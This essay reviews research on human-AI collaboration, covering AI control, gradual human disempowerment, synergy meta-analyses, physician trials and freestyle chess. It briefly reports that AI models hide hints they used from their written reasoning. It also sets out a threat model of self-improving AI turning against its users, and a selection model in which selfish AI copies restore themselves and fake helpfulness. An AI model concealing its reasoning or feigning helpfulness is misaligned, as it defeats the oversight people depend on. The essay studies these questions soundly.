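Slow responses also make it hard for people to work with AI agents. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would be delegating to him rather than having a conversation. Agents often do better when they take longer, so a designer may have to accept somewhat worse answers to let the person steer more often. A benchmark that scores the final answer would measure the drop in quality but not the benefit of more frequent steering.

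Records of how people work could just as easily be used to automate that work. Unger and Narayanan admit this, and mention that Meta is studying its own employees for that purpose. The steps an AI model shows also may not be the ones it used. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave AI models hints and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. If a lawyer corrects a step that played no part in the answer, the correction doesn't steer the model.

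AI research is an obvious place to try collaboration. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, contrast AI that improves itself with "co-improvement", in which people and AI do the research together and each gets better at it. They want developers to measure and train the skills this takes, such as choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors. They expect co-improvement to be faster than leaving AI to improve itself, because today's systems and people are good at different things, and safer, because people can redirect the work at each step.

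The safety argument is stronger than the argument about speed. To show how hard progress is, they list past breakthroughs that took human researchers great effort, but these examples don't show whether people and AI together will find the next one sooner than AI alone. They also expect AI to surpass humans "in all task metrics, and by a large margin" in the long run, and expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. At that point people would no longer speed up the research, and the only reason to keep them involved would be to decide its direction, which might not be reason enough for a laboratory in a hurry.

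### Whether people keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep control of AI without approving every action or isolating the system. Companies can audit a system before release, monitor it for unexpected behaviour and give it only the access it needs. They compare this with the defence against phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. Nobody can stop criminals from writing these emails, so the best protection is to filter incoming mail and block malicious websites.

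The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, because they give us more time, but doubts that they will work for long. Ordinary computer security assumes that your own software, such as a spam filter, isn't working against you and that attackers have limited resources. A spy agency can't assume either, so it also checks the loyalty of its own staff. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and eventually to pose the kind of threat that spy agencies guard against, so it thinks we must build AI that won't try to harm us. Narayanan accepts that a company may soon claim to have built self-improving AI, but denies that superintelligence would follow automatically, because drug trials and much other work outside the laboratory would still happen at their own pace.

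They also disagree about who decides how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as which offenders will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They infer that institutions are cautious when mistakes could do serious harm. AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a finding that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. The group checked that figure only against one doctor's impression of his colleagues, but its general point is strong, because a hospital can't audit or monitor a system it doesn't know its doctors are using.

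A reader quoted in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* thought Narayanan expected AI that could eventually run a whole company without human input, only later than other people expect it. In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan called a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", whether or not the AI shares our values. He thinks preventing it will be hard and will take policy and politics. If Hendrycks is right about competition, companies may move toward that future before policy can prevent it.

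## The case that people could lose their place in systems they share with AI

A joint system can do well while one of its parts does badly. Horses and carts moved goods for thousands of years, but when engineers built engines that did the horses' work better, the transport business grew and horses disappeared from it. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. People who fear that humans could lose their place in a similar way can accept that humans and AI form one system, and even that it will outperform anything before it. They doubt that the system will keep needing people, or that it will keep serving people it no longer needs.

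The comparison with horses leaves out an important difference, since people can own property and vote. The best-known version of the argument is an attempt to explain why ownership and votes might not be enough for people to keep their place.

### What keeps institutions on our side

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures mostly give people something like what they want. People steer these systems openly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But the systems also can't run without people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than open steering to make the systems serve people. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Unlike the case for AI as a rival, their argument doesn't depend on any AI seeking power or disobeying its owner.

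Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. A café sells you coffee because you have money, and you probably have money because somebody needs your work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. As wages shrink, people have less influence over what the economy produces. They might still live well on dividends or state payments while most economic activity had nothing to do with them. In a worse case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable.

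In a simplified model from the paper, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Ten years of rising pay would therefore not rule out a later collapse.

Culture depends on people too, because ideas need someone to believe and repeat them. Harmful ideologies have done terrible damage, but those that ruined their own communities tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such ideas going with few human believers. The paper gives a small real example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney and users posted their conversations with it online. The posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

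States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This is where the argument is easiest to test against history.

### A state that can do without its taxpayers

A hypothetical government raises 100 billion a year, 60 billion of it from a 40% tax on wages. Its finance minister cares only about revenue and is deciding whether to spend 1 billion on schools. If the pupils later earn a total of 5 billion more, the government gets 2 billion back in tax, so the minister builds the schools for the revenue alone. Workers can also make a credible threat to strike, because a month-long general strike would cost the government 5 billion in wage tax.

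Now suppose that AI does most of the work. Taxes on wages bring in only 6 billion, and taxes on company profits supply nearly all the rest. The same schools add just 0.5 billion to wages and return 0.2 billion to the treasury. If a billion spent on power stations for data centres still returns 2 billion, the minister builds those instead. A month-long general strike now costs the government 0.5 billion. The minister cares about people as much as before, but has less reason to educate them or listen to them.

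Governments that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are the nearest precedent. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without bargaining with taxpayers. That evidence is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A state that already answers to its voters may keep answering to them when it no longer needs their money.

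But an oil state still needs people to serve as police, soldiers and clerks, and those people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work too. If they are right, oil states are only a mild version of the problem, and Norway's example is less reassuring than it looks.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would shift the burden from the economy to the state. People would depend on government payments just as the government stopped needing its citizens. They think problems in one system generally spread to the others this way. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that might restrain them.

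This is a good reason not to rely on redistribution alone, but some forms of it give the state less power than others. A government can stop a monthly payment more easily than it can confiscate shares that people own outright.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in these scenarios feedback always makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He prefers the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also act on what they expect to happen, as when customers who wrongly fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives.

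He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. Institutions have adapted to new technology before, and many workers now have shorter hours, pensions and safety laws that factory owners once opposed. But workers won much of this when employers needed their labour and governments needed their taxes and military service. If AI removes that leverage, resistance would be most effective early, while strikes still cost employers money, but wages may be rising then and people may see the least reason to strike.

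Opposition could also fail, or lead to a conflict that leaves everybody worse off. Jedlička argues that a wider range of futures is possible but does not show that the good ones are more likely. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest that governments and researchers start by measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems.

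### Working at the machine's pace

People can also lose their place while keeping their jobs. Prospect's *Why artificial intelligence is no substitute for real learning* (2026) recounts how Garry Kasparov, after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. He compared the pair to a centaur, because the human sets the strategy and the machine supplies the power. The writer Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a person who assists a machine, making up for its defects and working at its relentless pace. Prospect gives the example of tens of thousands of people in developing countries who earn pennies per task labelling images or correcting chatbots.

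We can't tell from a joint system's accuracy which kind of centaur it contains. The radiologists who came to read nearly twice as many scans for blood clots each month could be either kind. A radiologist who can slow down for a difficult scan and overrule the program is a centaur, while one who must keep up with the queue and is there mainly to sign the reports is a reverse centaur, even if both make equally few mistakes. Woods's computer user of the 1980s, who fetched data for the machine, was an early example of a reverse centaur, though under less time pressure.

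Some technologists hope that people can keep up with AI by connecting their brains to computers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that this would help much. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, so the main limit is how fast the brain can make sense of what arrives. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles. The human part of a merged system might therefore contribute little. A merged trader would then lose to a fully automated rival, just as a trader who reads every order before the program sends it would.

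This doesn't apply where speed matters less. A client may spend a month choosing between two house designs that an architect's software produced in a minute, and the choice is still the most important part of the work. But clients get to choose because they are paying. If people no longer had the money or the legal right to say no, they would be easy to leave out, even if their slow decisions were wise.

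### Becoming a component

Evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have proposed that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) explains that natural selection would then act on the two together. Something similar happened well over a billion years ago, when one microbe began living inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy. Rainey (2023) notes that mitochondria still have their own genome and copy themselves, but are "in essence, subservient" to the cell.

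The absorbed microbe's descendants, mitochondria, lost most of their genes and the ability to live on their own. Human mitochondria have 37 genes, while most free-living bacteria have well over a thousand. Yet mitochondria are enormously numerous, so the merger was a success for the bacterium if success means having many descendants. Likewise, a large and well-fed humanity would not prove that people still ran their own affairs.

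The press release on idw, a German science news service, presents the loss of autonomy more positively, saying that it accompanied many of life's great transitions and led to more complex and stable organisation. That is true of the cell as a whole, but it is little comfort to people who expect to be in the position of the mitochondrion, which lost its independence when it became part of the cell. The release adds that the outcome will depend more on societies and governments than on the technology.

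For selection to act on a human and an AI together, such pairs would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their differences. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that this could happen if parents' AI devices passed their algorithms to their children's devices. For example, a couple might give their baby a copy of an assistant that has learned to manage their health and money. If families with better assistants raise more children, and those children receive copies, selection can favour the combination of family and assistant. Rainey argues that some transitions of this general kind are "imminently realizable".

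The objection is that today's AI has no such heredity. A child doesn't inherit a chatbot from its parents. Companies sell the same few models to millions of unrelated people and can replace every copy with one update, so selection has few inherited differences between families to act on. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, largely accepts this and describes current systems as having "persistence without descent". They can change the conditions in which humans evolve, but the human and the AI don't reproduce as a unit. He sees two other routes. AI systems could replicate and form partnerships with humans, or people could pass AI on as part of a child's development. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduced the journal issue containing his earlier proposal, called this line of enquiry "more speculative" than the others it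 covered.

Rainey also describes a less favorable outcome. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancer cells have escaped the body that produced them and now spread from animal to animal as separate lineages. AI resembles these cancers in that its host produced it, which isn't true of the ancestor of mitochondria.

I think the lack of heredity is enough to reject any claim that a human–AI individual is already forming. Gradual disempowerment could still happen, because an employer can stop needing people without any change in how people or AI systems reproduce.

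### What the formal models derive

Two mathematical models from 2026 describe when humans and AI can coexist. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates humans and AI that supply each other's needs under varying amounts of governance. With too little governance, one side can dominate or people can get stuck in an arrangement that benefits them only weakly, while too much holds back development. A moderate amount works well, which is not very surprising because the equations include governance as a stabilising force.

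Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine Butler's guess that machines will treat us kindly because they depend on us. Like Hendrycks, they treat AI systems as a population under natural selection. In their model, each copy of an AI uses either part of its resources to help humans or all of them to make more copies in each round of training and deployment. Occasionally a shared failure, such as a software or power supply fault, hits all the copies in a family at once. People then restore some of them, preferring those that have helped.

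Helping is therefore a kind of insurance. It slows a family's growth in ordinary rounds but saves more of its copies after a failure, so selection can favour it even if no AI intends anything. When restoration is the only thing people offer, the share of helpful activity that selection favours is:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each round, and c is the share of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. The accuracy s is the chance that people restore a helpful copy, and they restore a selfish one with chance 1 − s. The last quantity, a, is the AI's ability to restore itself as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. Results below zero count as zero, and results above one count as one.

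Suppose there is a 2% chance of failure and a 10% penalty for helping. If people always restore the right copies and the AI can't restore itself, selection favours an AI whose activity is 20% helpful. That share falls to about 15% if people are 95% accurate, and to less than 4% if the AI can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can. Once it can restore itself about a fifth as well, selection favours no help at all, however accurate people are.

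Even when some help survives, it may not be enough. If a helpful copy does as much good as a selfish one does harm, and AI's influence grows without limit as it becomes more common, humans need at least half of all AI activity to be helpful. The model gives different outcomes depending on whether AI still needs people:

| Can AI outgrow humans without their help? | Further condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
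| Yes | Helpful share stays above what humans need | Both populations grow |
| Yes | Helpful share stays below what humans need | AI grows and the human population falls towards zero |
| Yes | People's ability to restore AI grows with their numbers | Either of the above, partly by luck |
| No, it can't recover from failures alone | People's ability to restore AI vanishes if they do | The human population does not dwindle to nothing |

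The last outcome is the closest to Butler's. As the human population falls, people restore fewer AI systems, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm to humans. Luck matters in the third outcome because an early run of failures can hold AI back while the human population grows. In 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, humans won within ten human generations 52% of the time.

Lo and Zhao also find that punishing selfish AI systems isn't always enough to secure coexistence. In one example, people misjudge 10% of AI systems and punish those they consider selfish by limiting how many copies those systems make. Real helpfulness does best only if the punishment removes between about 12% and 56% of the copies. Selfishness does better under a lighter punishment, and a heavier one gives an advantage to faking helpfulness, because people sometimes punish honest systems by mistake.

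Some of these results depend on doubtful assumptions. The harm that selfish AI activity does to humans is built into the model rather than derived from anything about the economy. The model also uses population growth to measure how well humans are doing, and by that measure Japan has been doing badly for years for reasons unrelated to AI.

The treatment of human institutions is weaker still. Lo and Zhao treat the willingness to check AI systems as an inherited trait. Checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefit, so the people who check can die out in the model. A parliament can solve that problem much faster by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors. Lo and Zhao accept that real institutions could change the paper's conclusions.

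In one hopeful case, their model resembles an ordinary market. If people also reward helpful systems in normal times, and the extra reward makes up for what the systems lose by helping, selection favours complete helpfulness, no matter how well the AI can restore itself. But people would need enough money or other resources to keep rewarding a growing population of AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose those resources.

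Nobody can yet say which of these outcomes is likely. There is no record of shared failures of the kind in the model, so the chance of one is highly uncertain. It is also hard to estimate how accurately people will favour helpful systems, how well AI will restore itself, and how AI will affect human numbers. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI had no ability to restore itself. The helpful share reached the level humans need in only 2.4% of them. When they chose more favourable ranges for the chance of failure, the cost of helping, people's accuracy and the share humans need, the figure rose to 99.7%. They warn against reading either number as the probability of coexistence.

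## Do people with AI outperform the better of the two alone?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to add something to an AI's answers. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to people alone, to the AI alone and to people with the AI. Many experiments don't test the AI alone, so they can show whether people do better with the AI than without it (augmentation), but not whether people with the AI outperform the better of the two alone (synergy).

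Vaccaro and colleagues gathered experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The researchers found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, of which 74 met their conditions. Those 74 papers reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, each a single measured comparison.

The loss was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation), with a slight correction for small samples. Dividing by the spread lets researchers combine tests that are scored differently. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points, which is small by the usual conventions. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

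People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, or 6.4 points on the same test. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. The true gain may be smaller, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone.

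Outperforming the better of the two is a demanding standard, partly because nobody knows which is better until they have been tested. A website that hasn't yet tested a moderation program might sensibly use it alongside its human moderators, even if one of them would have done slightly better alone. Once the website has run the test, uncertainty is no longer a reason to use both. Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have.

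### Hotel reviews and birds

Results varied widely around the average. Combining people with AI produced a loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts, which people can leave to the AI while they supply the ideas.

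Which of the two was better alone mattered more. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

One team found both results in experiments that used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, but different tasks. On the fake hotel reviews described earlier, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

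Thomas Malone, one of Vaccaro's co-authors, thinks that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. A simpler explanation is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone classifying birds scores 81% even if they ignore the AI, so each good suggestion they accept improves on that, whereas someone judging hotel reviews has to abandon their own opinion repeatedly just to match the AI. Both explanations may be right, and these experiments can't separate them because the AI so rarely made the final decision.

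All of these AI systems predate current models, and most predate ChatGPT. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. Better models outperform people at more tasks, and on such tasks the combination did worse than AI alone. But today's chatbots also help with open-ended work, where the combination seemed to do better than either alone.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Simple arithmetic shows why people find it hard to improve on a good AI. Suppose that the AI is right with probability *a*, and that a person reviews every answer. The person fixes a share *r* of the AI's errors but spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Together they are right with probability:

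a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

The first part is the right answers that survive the review, and the second is the errors that the person fixes. The pair beats the AI only if the person fixes more answers than they spoil, which means that (1 − a)r must be larger than as. Dividing both sides by s(1 − a) gives the condition:

r/s > a/(1 − a)

For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 4. A person who fixes 30% of its errors and spoils 10% of its right answers has a ratio of 3, and the pair scores 72% + 6% = 78%. If the same person spoils only 5% of the right answers, the ratio is 6 and the pair scores 76% + 6% = 82%. The person still fixes the same share of errors but leaves more of the right answers alone. The invented radiologist whose program was right in 80% of cases fixed 20% of its errors and spoiled almost 9% of its right answers, a ratio of about 2.3.

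The condition gets much harder to meet as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Ratio the person must exceed | Most the person can spoil while fixing 30% of errors | Pair's score if the person fixes 30% and spoils 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 7.5% | 82% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6% | 91.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% | 94.4% |

So the same person raises the weakest of these systems by two points and lowers the best by more than four. In practice, people may interfere less with an AI that is rarely wrong, which would help. But they may also find its remaining errors harder to spot, or stop looking, as Bainbridge's operators did when nothing happened for half an hour. Human-computer chess teams have faced this problem the longest.

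The AI was equally accurate on the hotel reviews and the birds, so by the formula people needed the same ratio, 2.7, to improve on it in both. To reach 90% on the birds, they must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they spoiled none of its right answers. On the hotel reviews, they must have spoiled at least 5% of its right answers, and more if they fixed any errors.

A person can't outperform the better of the two by knowing only how accurate each is overall. Someone who knows only that the AI is right more often should follow it in every case, and will then just match it. To do better, they need some information about the particular case. Campagner and colleagues cite a mathematical result that synergy is generally impossible for a rule that uses only the two overall accuracies.

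All of this treats every mistake as equally serious, which a hospital would not. Suppose fixing one of the AI's errors does 50 times as much good as spoiling a correct answer does harm. The ratio a person must exceed with a 99% accurate AI then falls from 99 to about 2. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it can be right to keep people who prevent rare but terrible errors, even if an AI alone would be more accurate on average. But a hospital that relies on this argument should check that its staff do catch the terrible errors, since those could easily be the ones people miss.

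### Reasoning questions and product ideas

The arithmetic assumes that the person doesn't affect the AI's answers. That is true of a program that marks scans before anyone looks at them, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared people alone, AI models alone and people using AI on 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, a standard test for AI models. In the main experiment, 650 people answered some questions alone and others after chatting with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also gave each model the complete questions without a user.

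On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone and significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Across all subjects, GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by an average of 25 percentage points, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only five to nine. Users caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes to catch. Users also often worded the questions less clearly than the test did, which made the models less accurate. A person can therefore make an AI less accurate without overruling it, as also happens when lay people consult medical chatbots.

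*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) studied 667 people doing reasoning tasks with the same two models. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, but they compare people with AI to people without it, so by Vaccaro and colleagues' definition it is augmentation. The *ChatBench* results show that AI can greatly improve people's scores while the pair still does worse than the AI alone.

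Their more original finding is that solving problems alone and solving them with AI are distinct abilities. They estimated both for each person using item response theory, which examiners use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the candidate. People who were better at working out what others know and don't know did better with AI, but no better alone. This fits *ChatBench*, because a user who keeps in mind what the model hasn't been told will probably ask a fuller question. The weakest problem-solvers gained most from AI, though the strongest still had the best results.

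Both experiments used questions with known answers. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), in the journal *Organization Science*, describes a field experiment on creative work at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. Expert judges scored the results without knowing who had used AI.

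Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. The difference in average score between pairs with and without AI could easily be chance, but 15% of pairs with AI produced an idea in the top tenth, against about 6% of people working alone without it.

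The experiment did not include a group of ideas from GPT-4 alone. This is unfortunate, because the meta-analysis suggested that creative work was the most promising place to look for synergy. Many submissions consisted mostly of sentences the AI had written, so the AI might have scored as well without its users. Vaccaro and colleagues had already complained that experiments on generative AI usually omit a comparison with AI alone.

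The best evidence that the employees contributed something comes from an earlier stage of the workshop, when everyone wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with one time in five for a random choice. Participants with AI did so only about 37% of the time. Their ideas were good enough that the ones they chose were still better, but they seem to have become worse judges of their own work. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the chatbot may have flattered participants or that people understood ideas less well when they hadn't developed them alone.

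### Trials with physicians

Some trials with physicians do include the AI alone. In one of the best known, by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 American physicians worked through written descriptions of complicated cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Judges who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 marked their reasoning. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this trial the most rigorous test it found of generative AI on open-ended diagnosis.

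The physicians with GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, although GPT-4 alone did much better than they did. The two-point difference had a confidence interval from −4 to 8, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. Goh and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The physicians with GPT-4 did not take significantly longer over each case, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, so they probably did not spend much time disputing its suggestions.

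*From Tool to Teammate* tested a more structured way of working in a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customised GPT system first assessed the case independently. The system then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own were right 85% of the time, and those who gave their opinion first were right 82% of the time, compared with 75% with traditional resources.

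These gains are much larger than those in the trial by Goh and colleagues, which suggests that physicians can make better use of AI when the procedure makes them confront each disagreement. Different cases and models could also explain the contrast. The AI alone scored 90%, so there is still no sign of synergy. Neither way of working with the AI had a statistically significant difference in score from the AI alone, but the trial was so small that this is weak evidence that the clinicians matched it.

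Physicians may gain more from AI when deciding how to treat a patient than when diagnosing one. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians made treatment decisions in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. The higher scores are evidence of augmentation.

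### Helping people rely on the right answers

Reliance is how far a person follows a machine's output. It is well calibrated when the person follows right answers and rejects wrong ones (a high *r* and a low *s* in the arithmetic above). Designers have usually tried to improve reliance by showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference on average.

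A possible reason is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never found out whether they had been right. Only ten of the studies had any groups that saw the correct answers.

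People and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two when people got explanations but no correct answers, and 0.30 above it when they got both. This makes sense because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people can learn which explanations to believe only if they see the correct answers.

The evidence for this is still tentative. The gain rests on 24 effect sizes, and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned who saw the correct answers, so the studies that showed them may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies case by case and found that people learned to side with a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from. Siding with the AI brings a pair's score closer to the AI's but can't raise it above that. Outside the laboratory, a radiologist may wait weeks to learn whether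 a diagnosis was right, or may never find out.

An AI's confidence helps only if it is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time on every kind of case. One AI is right 80% of the time but always equally confident, so the person does best by always following it, and scores 80%. A second AI is right 78% of the time. It is confident in half the cases, where it is right 98% of the time, and unsure in the other half, where it is right 58% of the time. A person who follows the second AI when it is confident and decides alone otherwise will be right about 87% of the time, which is better than they could do with the first AI, even though the first is more accurate.

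Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, derived the conditions for this reversal and confirmed that it happens with real data. They took answers and confidence ratings from 145 people who had labelled distorted pictures, and paired them with 20 versions of image-recognition programs. The people never saw the programs' answers; a statistical rule chose between the two, after adjusting each side's confidence to match its track record. The study therefore shows how well a person and a program could do if their answers were combined properly, and most people are unlikely to combine them that well themselves.

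The form of the advice may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several formats on physicians reading radiology cases and reports that the format had a large effect. The model's standard answer raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

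Another approach is to decide in advance which parts of the job the person and the AI will each do, instead of asking people to review every answer. A publisher might let an AI check the references in a manuscript and leave the argument to an editor. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis tried this. Their average gain was 0.22, but the uncertainty was so large that the true effect could be a substantial loss. Malone told MIT Sloan that organisations should redesign the whole process instead of just handing out subtasks, which is close to what Engelbart recommended in 1962.

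### What the laboratory leaves out

Critics can object that these experiments measure the wrong part of human work. The experimenter has already chosen the problem, collected the relevant facts and decided what counts as a good answer. In most jobs, people do those things themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that they had to exclude tasks that people or AI can do only with the other's help, and that laboratory tasks may not represent how people use AI in practice. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) similarly criticizes experiments that compare people with and without AI for leaving out any task that neither people nor AI could attempt alone.

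In the trials with physicians, GPT-4 scored 92% on cases in which somebody had already decided what to ask, what to examine and which answers to write down. A doctor has to make those decisions with a real patient, who may say only that she has felt strange since Tuesday. At Procter & Gamble, participants likewise received problems from their own business units and did not have to discover them. Experiments that assign the problems also can't show whether AI would change which ones people take on, though Licklider's findings about his own work suggest it might.

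The objection is a good reason not to conclude from these trials that a hospital could do without doctors. It is a weaker argument for having a doctor approve every diagnosis, because a doctor who is essential for examining the patient can still make the AI's diagnoses worse by overruling them. It also doesn't show that many jobs are safe, since one person can choose the tasks for many AI systems.

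Laboratory experiments also leave out some human weaknesses. Participants know that someone is checking their work, and few have patients waiting or have just approved several hundred correct answers in a row. A fairer test would compare doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI on the whole job, from the patient's first complaint to the treatment, though for many jobs nobody could safely test AI alone.

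## Does the human contribution last as AI improves?

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that could beat them. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played the first match of Advanced Chess, his computer-assisted form of the game. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before. Kasparov's superior calculation counted for much less when both players had a computer.

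From 2005, "freestyle" chess tournaments let people enter with any help they liked. Two American amateurs using three computers won the first big tournament, against grandmasters who also had computers. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) concluded that weak players with a good method of working with machines could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who used machines with a worse method. People have often cited this result as a reason to expect a lasting partnership between humans and AI.

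### How long the centaurs lasted

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tested the centaurs' advantage in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants between 2005 and 2008 with about as many by chess programs (engines) playing alone, using a stronger engine from 2013 to check the moves. Freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 best scores for choosing the same move as the newer engine, but they did slightly worse than the engines on the average size of their errors. The engines' best results on that measure came from matches with more thinking time than most freestyle games allowed, so the comparison probably understates what people added. The study is decent evidence that centaurs had an advantage in those years, though not a huge one.

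People helped by steering the computer away from pointless lines and comparing the advice of different programs, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* (2013). The article drew on the economist Tyler Cowen. He had praised centaurs in a book, but in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) he warned that a turning point might be close. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur came third.

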